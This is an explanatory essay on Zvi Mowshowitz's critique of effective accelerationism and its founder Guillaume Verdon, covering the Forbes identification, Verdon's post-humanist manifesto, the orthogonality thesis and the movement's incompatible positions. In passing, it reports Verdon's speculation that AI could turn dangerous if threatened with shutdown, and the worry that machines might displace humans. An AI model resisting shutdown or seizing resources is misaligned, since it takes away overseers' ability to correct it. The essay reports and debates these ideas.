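# Zvi Mowshowitz's "Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists": a critique of effective accelerationism

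## The post, its author and the man it discusses

"Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists" is a December 2023 blog post in which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz criticises effective accelerationism and one of its founders. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022. Its supporters want the world to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible, and they oppose attempts to slow it down. The founder had become the movement's best-known voice on Twitter (now X) under the name "Beff Jezos", a play on Jeff Bezos. On 1 December 2023 Forbes reported that he was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer who was starting an AI chip company called Extropic.

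Mowshowitz responded within the week on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, and on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. The post appeared between 5 and 7 December. It is missing from the list of posts up to the afternoon of the 5th on GreaterWrong (2023), a mirror of LessWrong, and Mowshowitz dated an addition to the text 7 December. He wanted a "reference point" because people were talking about Jezos and the name might keep coming up. He told readers who weren't interested to skip the post, and repeated the advice in *AI #41*, his roundup of that week's AI news.

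Mowshowitz first argues that Forbes should never have printed Verdon's name. He then makes his most serious charge, that Verdon supports actions Verdon himself expects to kill everyone and would call the result good. Next he discusses the debates Verdon had turned down or backed out of, and one Verdon had just agreed to with the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. (That debate took place, and Mowshowitz wrote about it in *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*.) The rest of the post is about the movement. The journalist Mike Solana had called e/acc a funny meme and nothing more. Mowshowitz disagrees because, in his view, a mere meme would not have enemies or involve asking people which side they are on. He ends by arguing that the e/acc label covers several positions that contradict one another, and that anyone who holds one of the more reasonable ones should state it without using the label.

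Mowshowitz is known for reading widely and writing at length about what he reads. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, the podcast host Nathan Labenz introduces him as an "information hyperprocessor" whose summaries help educated people keep up with the news. In mid-December 2023, Mowshowitz told readers in *AI #42* that he had a first article coming out in Vox and plans for a non-profit. He thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, but he is enthusiastic about most other technology and says nearly everyone who shares his worry is too. He places himself and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who was among the first to warn of the danger, in the 99th percentile of support for nuclear power and for most other things people could build. Much of the post's bad temper comes from his being called a "decel", short for decelerationist, by people he agrees with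 on most questions outside AI.

### From a late-night joke to Andreessen's profile

The name "effective accelerationism" combines "effective altruism" and "accelerationism". Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and reasoning. Many of its members work on existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Accelerationism is an older body of theory, associated mainly with the British philosopher Nick Land, who saw capitalism and technology as forces that would transform society if allowed to speed up.

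Mother Jones described e/acc as a repudiation of effective altruism: altruists give their money to charity, while accelerationists want all tech money reinvested in tech companies. The two camps differ less on AI itself. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* points out that effective altruists often want a slower timeline but still want somebody to build AI.

One of e/acc's founders described how it began in an online audio discussion in March 2023, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said some twenty people were "riffing" at three or four in the morning. Over the next month or two they wrote down beliefs that, in his view, many people already held but had no word for, and "put a joke label on it". The label went viral. He also admitted that the group had never set out its case in full, because its members were busy and did not want to write 50,000-word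 rebuttals for LessWrong. Instead, they published principles and trusted the right readers to agree. A critic therefore has to reconstruct the doctrine from short manifestos and a great many tweets.

Verdon and three other pseudonymous authors published a newsletter in May 2022, and he announced the movement on Twitter as Jezos the same month. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, records reactions ranging from enthusiasm to several people asking what e/acc was. Verdon later conceded that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately unserious provocation, but the claim behind it was serious. Verdon and his allies argue, as Mollman (2023) summarises it in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, that pushing technology forward at nearly any cost is the only ethically justifiable course. The founders base this on physics, arguing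 that life spreads by capturing and using energy, so a civilisation advances as it uses more.

E/acc pushed back against the alarm about AI in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI". Asparouhova reads e/acc as a reaction to how strange it was that technologists were so afraid of their own work. But she thinks it caught on with technologists who had nothing to do with AI because it countered public worry about the tech industry as a whole, not because of the quarrel over AI. In her account, e/acc's followers feared that this worry had become entrenched enough to snuff out technology. Her list of supporters includes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen; Garry Tan, the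 head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator; a co-founder of the software company Notion; and a former US state official. Andreessen, Tan and some of the others added "e/acc" to their profiles.

Andreessen went further in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he blamed regulation for stagnating and demoralising human ingenuity and saw developing technology faster, especially AI, as the only viable way forward. He named the Jezos account among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

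A month later, on 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Many accelerationists blamed effective altruism for the episode. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing in *AI #41* that the directors who fired Altman were doing their duty, because he had reportedly misled the board for years and had tried to take control of it. Mowshowitz also thought the affair had ruined the conversation about AI, which he said was already bad and became much worse over the following month.

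### How Forbes identified Verdon

Forbes published its article two weeks after Altman's dismissal. The reporter, Emily Baker-White, matched details that Jezos had given about himself with the many public facts about Verdon. Verdon is a Canadian who studied at McGill and Waterloo, worked on quantum computing at Google and contributed to its TensorFlow Quantum software. Forbes then had the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver compare Jezos's voice with Verdon's, and the analysis supported the match.

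Forbes said it printed the name because doing so was in the public interest. Solana obtained some of Baker-White's emails and reported in Pirate Wires' *Thot Police* (2023) that Baker-White and her editors had discussed the question and reached this judgment together. He meant this to condemn Forbes, since it showed that naming people was the policy of a whole desk. It can as easily count in Forbes's favour, because a newsroom ought to debate naming someone before doing it.

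Solana thought the reason absurd. He described Verdon as a man with "so little influence or power", the owner of an early-stage startup and an account with 50,000 followers, and he suspected that Andreessen and Tan were the real targets. But the account had some influence, whatever its follower count. Andreessen had listed it among his patron saints only weeks before, and at a defence forum that same December Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, warned against "effective acceleration", the movement's name or close to it.

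Verdon also had a financial interest in the debate, since he was arguing in public against restraints on AI while building a company that would sell hardware for it. Extropic was in stealth mode, meaning that it kept its work out of sight, and people who read Jezos could not look up who had invested in him or what he stood to gain. An earlier dispute had raised the same issue. After BuzzFeed named the founders of the Bored Ape Yacht Club, a lucrative collection of crypto art, Vice's *Bored Apes, BuzzFeed and the Battle for the Future of the Internet* warned of an internet on which powerful people would "only be as accountable as they choose to be". Forbes could perhaps have reported on the startup without naming Verdon, but there were so few companies of its kind that he might soon have been identified anyway.

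### The case for leaving pseudonyms alone

Mowshowitz opposes all doxxing, which means publishing a pseudonymous writer's real identity without consent. He states this rule partly in the rhymes of a children's book. He says journalists should respect a pseudonym even when its owner promotes policies that you believe will probably kill you and everyone you love. If they do publish the name, he thinks they should at least admit that this is doxxing.

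Mowshowitz sees nothing wrong with "using a pseudonym with a cumulative reputation" if a writer feels they need one to get a message out. Unlike a throwaway account, such a name has a history. Readers can hold Jezos to what he wrote last year, and his reputation suffers if he turns out to be a fool or a liar. Mowshowitz's own critique supports this, since almost everything in it concerns Jezos's posts and would stand even if nobody had heard of Guillaume Verdon.

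But a reputation of this sort reflects a writer's arguments and conduct, and reveals very little about his investments. Mowshowitz does not address the investments, which were the stronger part of Forbes's case. He treats the question as closed, reporting that he had yet to see anyone defend the decision. However, Solana mentions that Alex Konrad, a Forbes journalist who contributed to the article, had defended it on X.

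The fiercest reaction Mowshowitz saw came from Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and had been through something similar. In 2020 the New York Times planned to print his surname in an article about his previous blog, Slate Star Codex. The article was going to be friendly, but Alexander believed that printing his name would put him in danger, so he deleted the blog, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted in *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*.

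In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 305*, Alexander wrote that he disagreed with Jezos on the issues but that doxxing "isn't acceptable". He blocked Baker-White on X, promised not to link to Forbes for at least a year, and swore never to give an interview to any of its journalists. People had excused the exposure of Alexander's own name by saying that he had already revealed it elsewhere and so was "asking for it". He argued that even they should agree that this case crossed a line, because Forbes had identified Jezos by running voice recognition on his podcast appearances.

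Alexander's account omits that Forbes also used details Jezos himself had made public, which is a more ordinary kind of reporting than voice forensics. Alexander's point still holds, though less strongly, because revealing details about your life is very different from publishing your name. If anything, the voice comparison is more troubling for other pseudonymous writers, who can be careful about biographical details but can hardly appear on a podcast without revealing their voices.

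Solana says that Verdon gave Forbes its interview under "extreme emotional duress", but the day after the article appeared, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name. He admitted that he was Jezos, declared victory and began to promote Extropic. Mowshowitz called this "totally the right strategic play". On 8 December Verdon gave his side of the story on a podcast, Upstream's *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). Four days later Extropic announced 14.1 million dollars in seed funding, and by the end of the year he had appeared on Lex Fridman's much larger show. His response doesn't settle whether Forbes was right to name him, because the editors could not have known that he would take it so well, and someone with a more nervous employer or a less marketable company might have fared much worse.

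In the interview, Verdon told Forbes, in words that Studio Dirt repeats, that he was "just a gentle Canadian" and that the intensity of Jezos was "what gets algorithmically amplified". Mowshowitz, by contrast, had written that whatever else one said about Jezos, the man believed in something and owned it. If Verdon had been exaggerating to suit Twitter's algorithm, his most alarming statements may be a poor guide to what he thinks, and the charge that he accepts human extinction rests on taking some of those statements literally.

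## Whether e/acc's founder accepts human extinction

Mowshowitz charges in a heading that "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone", and adds below it that Jezos "believes that would be good, actually". On this account, Jezos expects extinction, backs the policies that lead to it and approves of the result, though someone could easily hold one of these views without the others.

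Later in the post, Mowshowitz makes a much milder accusation. He understands Jezos to be saying that growth, technology and capitalism must come before nearly everything else, "including the risk of human extinction". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also accept some risk of extinction, since they signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 and went on building AI.

Mowshowitz offers as evidence statements that he is "rather confident" Jezos would consider accurate. He exempts most of the movement, writing that surveys show perhaps 15% of the people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles endorse the founder's position. He doesn't name the surveys or report how they worded the question.

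Verdon has since told the film-maker John Greer that Jezos is an "instrumental character", whom he placed at the opposite extreme from the opinion he wanted to shift, and that he keeps his nuanced arguments for longer formats. Greer and the physicist Steve Hsu were interviewing him for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 episode of Hsu's podcast. That interview and the movement's 2022 manifesto are long enough to show what Verdon thinks when he isn't writing to suit a social media algorithm.

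### The future in the manifesto

Verdon and the pseudonymous Bayeslord wrote *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* in July 2022, during what Verdon remembers as his last two weeks of holiday before Extropic. It is a list of bullet points, and its argument starts with topics far removed from AI.

The first idea is "dissipative adaptation", which they take from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter that receives a steady supply of energy can rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives it off as heat. The part of the energy available to do work is called free energy. In the simplest case, it equals total energy minus temperature times entropy, a rough measure of disorder. A hot cup of tea in a cold room has some free energy, but none is left once the tea and the room reach the same temperature.

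Verdon and Bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They think this explains why life copies itself, since more organisms use up free energy faster. In their account, evolution is a special case of this principle, and intelligence is a faster way to adapt, because an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. They then suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

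They move up from single minds to "meta-organisms", such as companies and states, which compete for resources. They call capitalism a form of intelligence because it directs those resources to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilisation as a whole. They want to speed this process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity". The phrase comes from Nick Land. Low (2023), reposting a press article on the movement, explains it as the point at which technology would outstrip our ability to contain it.

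The manifesto's next passages are the ones that matter for the extinction charge. E/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations, and it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, which for humans is brain cells. Some of the founders, including Verdon, call themselves post-humanists. They believe that consciousness must move to non-biological material to reach the stars, where most of the free energy is, and that working directly on this move is one of the best things a person can do.

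The authors think people who want to keep the human form are making the same mistake as those who put the Earth at the centre of the solar system. They argue that we would never have existed if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks from itself".

An obvious worry about this future is that the machines might be clever but feel nothing. Verdon and Bayeslord respond in one bullet point that nobody need fear such "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage over them.

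### Where the physics stops

The word "exponentially" has a real source. The manifesto relies on a result associated with the physicists Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. If the process produces an amount of entropy ΔS, then

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

where k is Boltzmann's constant. Because k is tiny, even a small production of entropy makes the reverse absurdly unlikely. Eggs break and don't reassemble.

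But the formula gives only a ratio, which doesn't determine how often either thing happens. Diamond is less stable than graphite at room temperature, but it turns into graphite too slowly for anyone to notice. Similarly, thermodynamics can permit a civilisation to spread across the galaxy without implying that one will do so within a thousand years, or ever.

The formula also doesn't show which of two futures is more likely. A galaxy of machines, a quiet planet of humans and a dead Earth are all consistent with the laws of physics. To show that the first is more probable than the second, Verdon would have to know how easily matter can get from its present state to each, which depends on obstacles, accidents and people's decisions.

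In a comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one reader challenges the idea that people should want what the universe favours by imagining a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer. The doctor explains that her death is the will of the universe and that her body will return useful nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. Another reader defends the manifesto, replying that the idea is to recognise that life is worth expanding, and that a disease that kills people gets in the way of that.

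This is a sensible reply, but it gives up the claim to derive morality from physics. A forest fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest does, yet e/acc's supporters don't favour fires. They value life and intelligence, as most people would, and that preference doesn't follow from the equations. In 2026 Verdon told Hsu that he wants to maximise the "coherence time" of civilisation, roughly how long it keeps itself going. This goal rules out favouring the fire, but it is still a value he has chosen and not one he has derived from physics.

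The manifesto is also inconsistent about whether the future it describes is inevitable. If it is, the movement has nothing to do, but if people can stop it, the movement needs a reason to favor it other than inevitability. In the interview, Verdon says nobody has the power to stop progress, yet he spends much of the conversation warning that frightened people might kill AI "in the womb".

### Do Yudkowsky and Verdon disagree about facts?

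According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thought he and Verdon might have nothing to debate, because they don't seem to disagree about which actions cause which outcomes. They disagree about whether the same outcome is good, as Verdon says, or terrible, as Yudkowsky thinks. Mowshowitz reads the dispute the same way. A future without people contains nothing Mowshowitz values, and he would like Verdon to say openly that their values differ.

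One reader answered that a debate which established this much would be quite valuable. Another quoted an example, apparently in Yudkowsky's words, of a factual claim the two men could argue about. Its imagined speaker predicts, "as an empirical fact about the universe", that AIs of almost any design will care about other minds for their own sake, experience the universe with wonder, forbid slavery, and raise any humans who ask to equality with themselves. The speaker would also back off if shown to be wrong. The reader who quoted this said it was, with some caveats, "pretty much what I actually believe", though it reads as a parody of what an optimist would have to believe.

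That reader said his real point of disagreement was the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Yudkowsky once included the thesis in a list of claims, writing that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal" and that AIs are "not automatically nice". Replying to the list point by point, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but found the rest of this point too full of jargon to judge.

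The thesis is about what is possible, and another commenter offered a neat argument for it. Suppose that every very intelligent mind really does care about others. Put one of these kind minds in a simulation and keep asking it to predict what a ruthless maker of paperclips would do next. Outside the simulation, a machine carries out each prediction, and the mind's memory is wiped each time. The whole system now makes paperclips ruthlessly, using the intelligence of the kind mind inside. (The kind mind might guess what its predictions were for and start lying, but then the argument needs only a better simulation.)

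One reader suggested that minds devoted to something like paperclips could exist but would be very unlikely to arise, and that even aliens would plausibly be conscious and curious and have some kind of social feeling. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this view in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider the arguments that an intelligent mind must love novelty or it would get stuck, must have a sense of beauty because mathematicians use theirs to make discoveries, and must be fair because cheats lose trading partners. They reply that a mind might, for instance, explore whenever exploring is useful, without enjoying it or wanting a universe full of it.

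*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, from the same supplement, responds to people who think humans are nothing special. It argues that superintelligence is likely to produce outcomes that are horrifying from a "cosmopolitan perspective", one that respects very different kinds of minds. Most possible minds aren't cosmopolitan. If we build one that isn't, it will probably take the resources around it and leave no room for other civilisations, including strange and wonderful ones.

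Verdon should care about this because he says he wants variety and dreads a single dominant AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, carelessly built AI would lead to a future that is bad by his own standards. The two sides therefore have facts to argue about, and Yudkowsky was too quick to say that they agree on the consequences.

### The objections on LessWrong

LessWrong is generally unfriendly to e/acc, but some of its readers thought Mowshowitz had treated Verdon unfairly. One complained that the post showed "a great deal of incuriosity" about what Verdon thinks and focused on what Yudkowsky thinks Verdon thinks. This reader pasted in the passages on post-humanism from the manifesto, which had been public for well over a year, and suggested starting there. Another reader blamed the tone of the whole debate when someone could spend so long on Verdon and still miss his position.

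The pasted passages mention consciousness several times, and the reader called the accusation that Verdon doesn't care about it "literally entirely false". This is right as a reading of the manifesto. Verdon and Bayeslord want to carry the "light of consciousness" to the stars, and they wouldn't have reassured anyone about zombies if they thought zombies were fine. The same reader suspected that some of the hatred came from confusion over terms. He would be content to exist as an upload, a copy of his mind running on a computer. Verdon would call that post-human, while many other people would call it transhuman and wouldn't consider it extinction.

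Still, much now depends on the one bullet point about zombies, and nobody in the discussion could offer much evidence about it. One reader wanted a citation from both sides. Another thought that conscious systems probably have an advantage, since evolution wouldn't otherwise have produced them, but doubted that the advantage extends to happiness or fun. A third noted that the first human-level AI seems unlikely to be conscious, which gives people who want to preserve consciousness a reason to go slowly. I think this last point is the most damaging, because it makes e/acc's own aims a reason to oppose its policy.

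The fullest defence came from a reader's friend, and the reader posted it with permission. The friend describes e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", whose supporters believe that markets naturally align different parties' interests. Killing humanity would destroy an enormous amount of value, the friend argues, so an AI in a market economy wouldn't do it. The friend adds that a world with less consciousness is worse by e/acc's own standard, so Verdon can't be in favour of a massacre. On this account, if humans stopped having children, or an asteroid killed them all, he would simply be glad that some conscious beings were left.

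This position is coherent and answers the charge that Verdon *expects* everyone to die, but it doesn't show that markets would protect people. Trade protects those who have something to sell and are too hard to rob. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, capitalism gives resources to whatever is useful to civilisation. If machines come to do everything better and more cheaply than humans, capitalism would move resources away from humans without anyone breaking a contract.

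The friend also argued that effective altruists are in no position to complain, because anyone who thinks that the species of a mind doesn't matter, and that we should maximise what is good, has to accept much the same future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a similar point in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Whatever a utilitarian wants to maximise, he argues, "squishy inefficient human bodies" are unlikely to be the best use of the atoms, so "the utilitarians have paperclipper problems, too". This is a good reply to a strictly utilitarian effective altruist who pretends to be shocked by Verdon, but it doesn't answer Mowshowitz, who says he wants people to survive.

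### What Verdon said in 2026

Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone who accepts that better minds may come along, but is attached to "this ape body" and thinks nothing could make up for the loss of humans.

Verdon replied that he understood the feeling, because evolution selects against those who don't care about passing on their genes. But he wants people to step back from the competition and consider all the tribes, genes and ideas at once. He sees everything alive as part of the same rare and precious state of matter, and thinks we need a "substrate-agnostic morality", one that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. He is interested in aligning machines with people, and also in aligning human culture with the "persistence of machines".

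He then laid out the options. Humans can stay as they are, in which case they "progressively become low fitness and die out". They can change quickly while remaining biological, perhaps with AI guiding changes to their genes. Or they can merge with machines through wearable devices or implants. Purely synthetic minds with no tie to humanity will exist alongside them. Verdon expects all of this to happen somewhere, and he is "at peace with all these paths".

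Much of the rest is more hopeful. The founder wants to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither humans nor AIs are parasites on the other. He points out that a brilliant human brain runs on 20 watts and that biology is "totally underexplored". He thinks people who believe in the biological substrate should accelerate it, and he expects AI to give us longer lives and higher intelligence. He would upload himself, though he doesn't need to live forever.

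E/acc's founder doesn't expect current AI to attack us. He described today's models as machines that start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, with little interest in surviving. If that changed, he thinks the danger would come largely from humans who threatened to unplug them or bomb the data centres. He also believes that dwelling on AI doom makes it more likely. This is a weak point in his case, because building safe systems usually requires engineers to think about how those systems might fail. But he worries about provoking a war between humans and machines and says he is trying to avoid one, so it is hard to describe him as wanting everyone dead.

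Consciousness has a smaller place in the interview than in the manifesto. Verdon mentions that the question of machine consciousness is becoming serious. When he explains what makes a future good, however, he measures it in captured free energy and in intelligence, which he calls "the ultimate good". Suffering, he told Hsu, is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and pleasure and pain are noisy signals of how likely a creature is to persist. A civilisation of zombies that captured the energy of a thousand stars would do very well by this measure. So the reader who defended Verdon on LessWrong was right about the text of 2022, but would have a harder time with the Verdon of 2026. (In between, Verdon had conceded to Connor Leahy that growth isn't his only final value.)

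### Wanting extinction, accepting it and thinking it unlikely

Discussions of extinction often group together people who want different things. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* distinguishes philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists, who would like our species to disappear and leave nothing similar behind, from people in Silicon Valley who imagine a "posthuman" species replacing us. Some in the second group hope to cause that replacement, while others just don't mind it.

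Verdon wants the successors. He and Bayeslord urged people to work on moving consciousness to other substrates, and his company builds hardware for AI. But neither the manifesto nor the interview contains any wish for human extinction. The talk of symbiosis suggests that Verdon wants machines to settle the galaxy and people to be around to see it.

There is much better evidence that Verdon accepts the end of humanity as we know it. He predicts that people who stay unmodified will die out, and he doesn't treat this as a loss that anyone should try to prevent. When critics brought up his "stated comfort" with machines replacing biological humans, a supporter named Pandey told The Independent that this would be evolution rather than extinction. That reply works if people gradually turn themselves into something else and keep their memories and attachments, but not if unrelated machines outcompete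 them, an outcome Verdon also accepts.

Verdon thinks a sudden catastrophe in which AI kills everyone is unlikely, and he wants to avoid it. Mowshowitz's heading goes further than Verdon's longer statements support. Those statements support the milder claim that Verdon puts growth ahead of the survival of the human species in its present form. Mowshowitz would find that nearly as bad, as would most people who want their grandchildren to be recognisably human. When Hsu brought up people who would veto any future without the "ape-like thing", Verdon answered that his message had always been to "accelerate or die".

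## One label for incompatible positions

Verdon's calm about the end of the human species is a minority view even among people who put "e/acc" in their profiles, if the surveys Mowshowitz mentions are right. Later in the post, he says these people are united mostly by a common opponent.

### Effective altruism's Waluigi

Mowshowitz calls e/acc a "Waluigi" to effective altruism's Luigi. In Nintendo's Mario games, Waluigi is the arch-rival of Luigi, Mario's brother. LessWrong readers also knew the name from the "Waluigi effect", the suspicion that training a chatbot to play one character makes it easier to get it to play the opposite.

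On this model, e/acc's supporters form their opinions by inverting their opponents' opinions. The New Atlantis draws a contrast that fits this model well, between people in AI safety, who put avoiding risk ahead of acting, and effective accelerationists, who say we will only learn by doing. Mowshowitz thinks the inversion also explains much of the movement's toxicity. In his opinion, anyone who adopts the name adopts a straw man's position. He calls it the pro-technology version of "Lawful Stupid", a role-players' joke about characters who follow their code into obvious disaster, and he says the same of Andreessen's manifesto.

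The comparison fits the name and the tone better than the doctrine. Verdon and Bayeslord started from thermodynamics, and they could hardly have got there by contradicting effective altruists. The article that Low reposted describes leaders of the movement branching out into cryptocurrencies and nuclear fusion, and people worried about AI don't generally object to fusion. A reader posted a friend's defence of e/acc on LessWrong, in which the friend quoted someone who saw the whole dispute as "transhumanist infighting", a quarrel between people who share most of their premises.

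Mowshowitz also concedes that America's two main parties are to some extent Waluigis to each other. So the comparison describes a feud well, but readers can't use it to judge which side is being stupid.

### Thirteen ways to be e/acc

On 7 December Mowshowitz expanded his list of the positions that people hold under the label, and he repeated it in February 2024 when he wrote about Verdon's debate with Leahy. It covers people who:

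- accept human extinction as an outcome, as he says Jezos does
- trust that technology always works out for the best, so superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will too
- don't believe such AI will ever be real, and just want to build useful tools
- worry mainly about the wrong humans having power over other humans
- think every alternative to building superintelligence is either impossible or a tyranny, so we should build it fast and hope
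- see any attempt to steer or slow AI, or sometimes any regulation of it, as a tyranny worse than all the alternatives
- assume that humans will stay in control of machines smarter than themselves, so what matters is which humans
- expect stagnation and decline otherwise, and would take even some chance of success
- think superintelligence is a long way off and leave the worrying for later
- want to side with whoever has power in their own circles
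- like being provocative on Twitter
- want to live forever and see AI as their shot at it
- go by a general feeling that technology is good and regulation bad.

Someone who doesn't believe in superintelligence and someone who hopes it will keep him alive forever can both think that nobody should slow the AI companies down. But they disagree about the most basic fact in the discussion, which is whether superintelligence is a real prospect. A sudden leap in AI would delight the one who hopes for immortality, but it would remove the sceptic's whole reason for being relaxed.

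Verdon expects unmodified people to die out, which makes him an awkward ally for anyone who assumes that humans will stay in control. If machines end up with everything, it hardly matters which humans owned them. The positions also conflict over regulation. Someone who fears a few people gaining too much power might welcome a law that stopped one company from controlling superintelligence, which anyone who considers every AI law tyranny would have to oppose.

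Some of the thirteen positions are compatible. Many people believe that technology usually turns out well, that the alternative is stagnation and that regulators tend to make things worse. Mowshowitz marks several entries as variations on others, and wanting to annoy people on Twitter is a motive rather than a position. Political coalitions also often join people with different reasons, which isn't usually considered dishonest. But here the reasons determine when a supporter should change sides. Someone who is relaxed only because superintelligence is far away should become less relaxed as it gets closer, which is harder after a year of calling the other side "decels".

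According to Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), Verdon regards e/acc as a framework for people to "fork", a programmers' word for copying a project and developing the copy in your own direction. This is his answer to the complaint that e/acc has no single doctrine. People did fork it. Studio Dirt reproduces a tweet from September 2023 with the challenge "name 10 e/acc forks", and another that describes the labels as "pronouns for tech people". But programmers who fork a project usually give the copy a new name, so that users know which version they have. If someone holds a mild version of e/acc and keeps the original name, other people can't tell from the name which version they hold.

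The guessing had social consequences. *Do I count as e/acc for exclusion purposes?*, a question on LessWrong, came from someone who had heard that party hosts in Berkeley turned e/acc supporters away on philosophical grounds, and who wanted to know whether to stay at home. The poster thought that AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly anything a human can, was nowhere close, and compared AI safety work to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission in Victorian times. The poster saw no need to stop e/acc's supporters, since they wouldn't succeed any time soon, and was in that sense "functionally e/acc". But the poster would have sympathised with efforts to restrain AGI if it had been near, and was therefore also "theoretically decel".

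One reader replied that the hosts cared about e/acc's attitude to extinction, not anyone's views on regulation, and asked, "So how do you feel about human extinction?" Another pasted in Mowshowitz's list with the matching entries in bold. The writer found this very helpful and called extinction an acceptable risk. The writer also argued that Neanderthal extinction had been an acceptable outcome, so a world containing only posthumans would be too, "for some values of posthuman". A host who knew only that this guest was "e/acc" would have been wrong about the guest's timeline and would only by luck have been roughly right about extinction.

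### Meme or movement

When Solana defended Verdon against Forbes, he wrote that e/acc was just a funny meme in favour of technology, not a cult or even a movement. (He added that effective altruism increasingly did look like a cult.) Mowshowitz calls this "gaslighting". He replies that a meme doesn't involve declaring people enemies and demanding that everyone treat them as criminals, putting badges of loyalty in profiles, or writing multiple manifestos. Nor does it involve persecution complexes, which Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, had noticed among e/acc's supporters.

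A LessWrong reader objected that groups of people who share a meme certainly do all these things. The reader argued that a rare meme could turn those who absorb it into "rude unthinking fanatics" before it has created a movement. The reader didn't think Solana was being honest either, but saw little point in arguing over the word.

The objection is correct, but it barely weakens Mowshowitz's argument. His complaint is about how e/acc's supporters behave, and they behave that way whatever we call them. The word matters more to Solana, because nobody expects a joke to be true. Jezos left himself the same defense by calling e/acc "a memetic optimism virus", "a meta-religion" and "not a cult" at various times. Some people were clearly joking, as when Altman told Jezos on Twitter, "you cannot outaccelerate me." But in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism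 Forum, someone who had listened to Jezos in live audio sessions was convinced that he and his friends were serious, and described their philosophy as a worship of entropy.

### "E/acc or decel?"

By late November 2023 the business press was using the movement's division between "doomers" and accelerationists. Lichtenberg's (2023) Fortune report on Andreessen's reaction to Altman's dismissal opened with that division and described Andreessen's tweets as an "I told you so" in the style of e/acc.

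Mowshowitz thinks the question "are you for acceleration, or are you a doomer?" is nearly useless, except for what it reveals about the person asking. He thinks anyone who hadn't already taken the full accelerationist position would ask a better question. He adds that people increasingly said "decel" because "doomer" wasn't enough of a slur. His example is Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, whose post on the subject he found rude and irrelevant. Khosla strongly supports nuclear power, and so do nearly all the people he was criticising.

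An accelerationist could reply that opposing a single technology is what worries them. The people who held back nuclear power weren't against technology in general either, but they thought nuclear power was an exception. Mowshowitz's enthusiasm for reactors doesn't show that AI is different. He needs a separate argument for that, and he has one, which is that nobody has ever built a machine that could outthink everyone.

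His argument about tactics is stronger. People who frame the debate as "e/acc vs. decel" assume that nobody would choose to be a decel, and he warns that they are "in for a rude awakening" outside one part of Twitter and Silicon Valley. In the technology world, their opponents are mostly libertarians with one unusual worry. Among voters, even the more reasonable e/acc positions are "deeply unpopular". Raimondo had just given him an example when she warned the defence forum against "effective acceleration" and said, "You can't break things when you are talking about AI." He thought the whole approach was "almost designed to generate a backlash".

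### The offer of a trade

Mowshowitz had tried to head off this fight earlier in 2023, when he looked for a reason why Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, both of whom he admires, were making what he considered bizarrely poor arguments about AI. He theorized that they believed society has only one dial for progress. On this view, any restriction, however sensible, turns the dial down for housing and energy as well as for AI, so people should cheer for progress and not fuss over whether each argument is sound. He thought there was a lot of truth in this. Given the dial, he would turn it all the way up, even allowing for AI, because a more prosperous and less desperate society would make better decisions.

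Mowshowitz therefore proposed some trades. People worried about AI would campaign harder for progress in housing, energy, medicine and science, and the enthusiasts would put more effort into those areas too. Enthusiasts who were tired of hearing about extinction could decline to discuss it instead of answering with bad arguments. The worried side could also ask less often for a slowdown and more often for money. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, for example, suggested matching every dollar spent on making AI more capable with a similar amount spent on stopping it from killing us.

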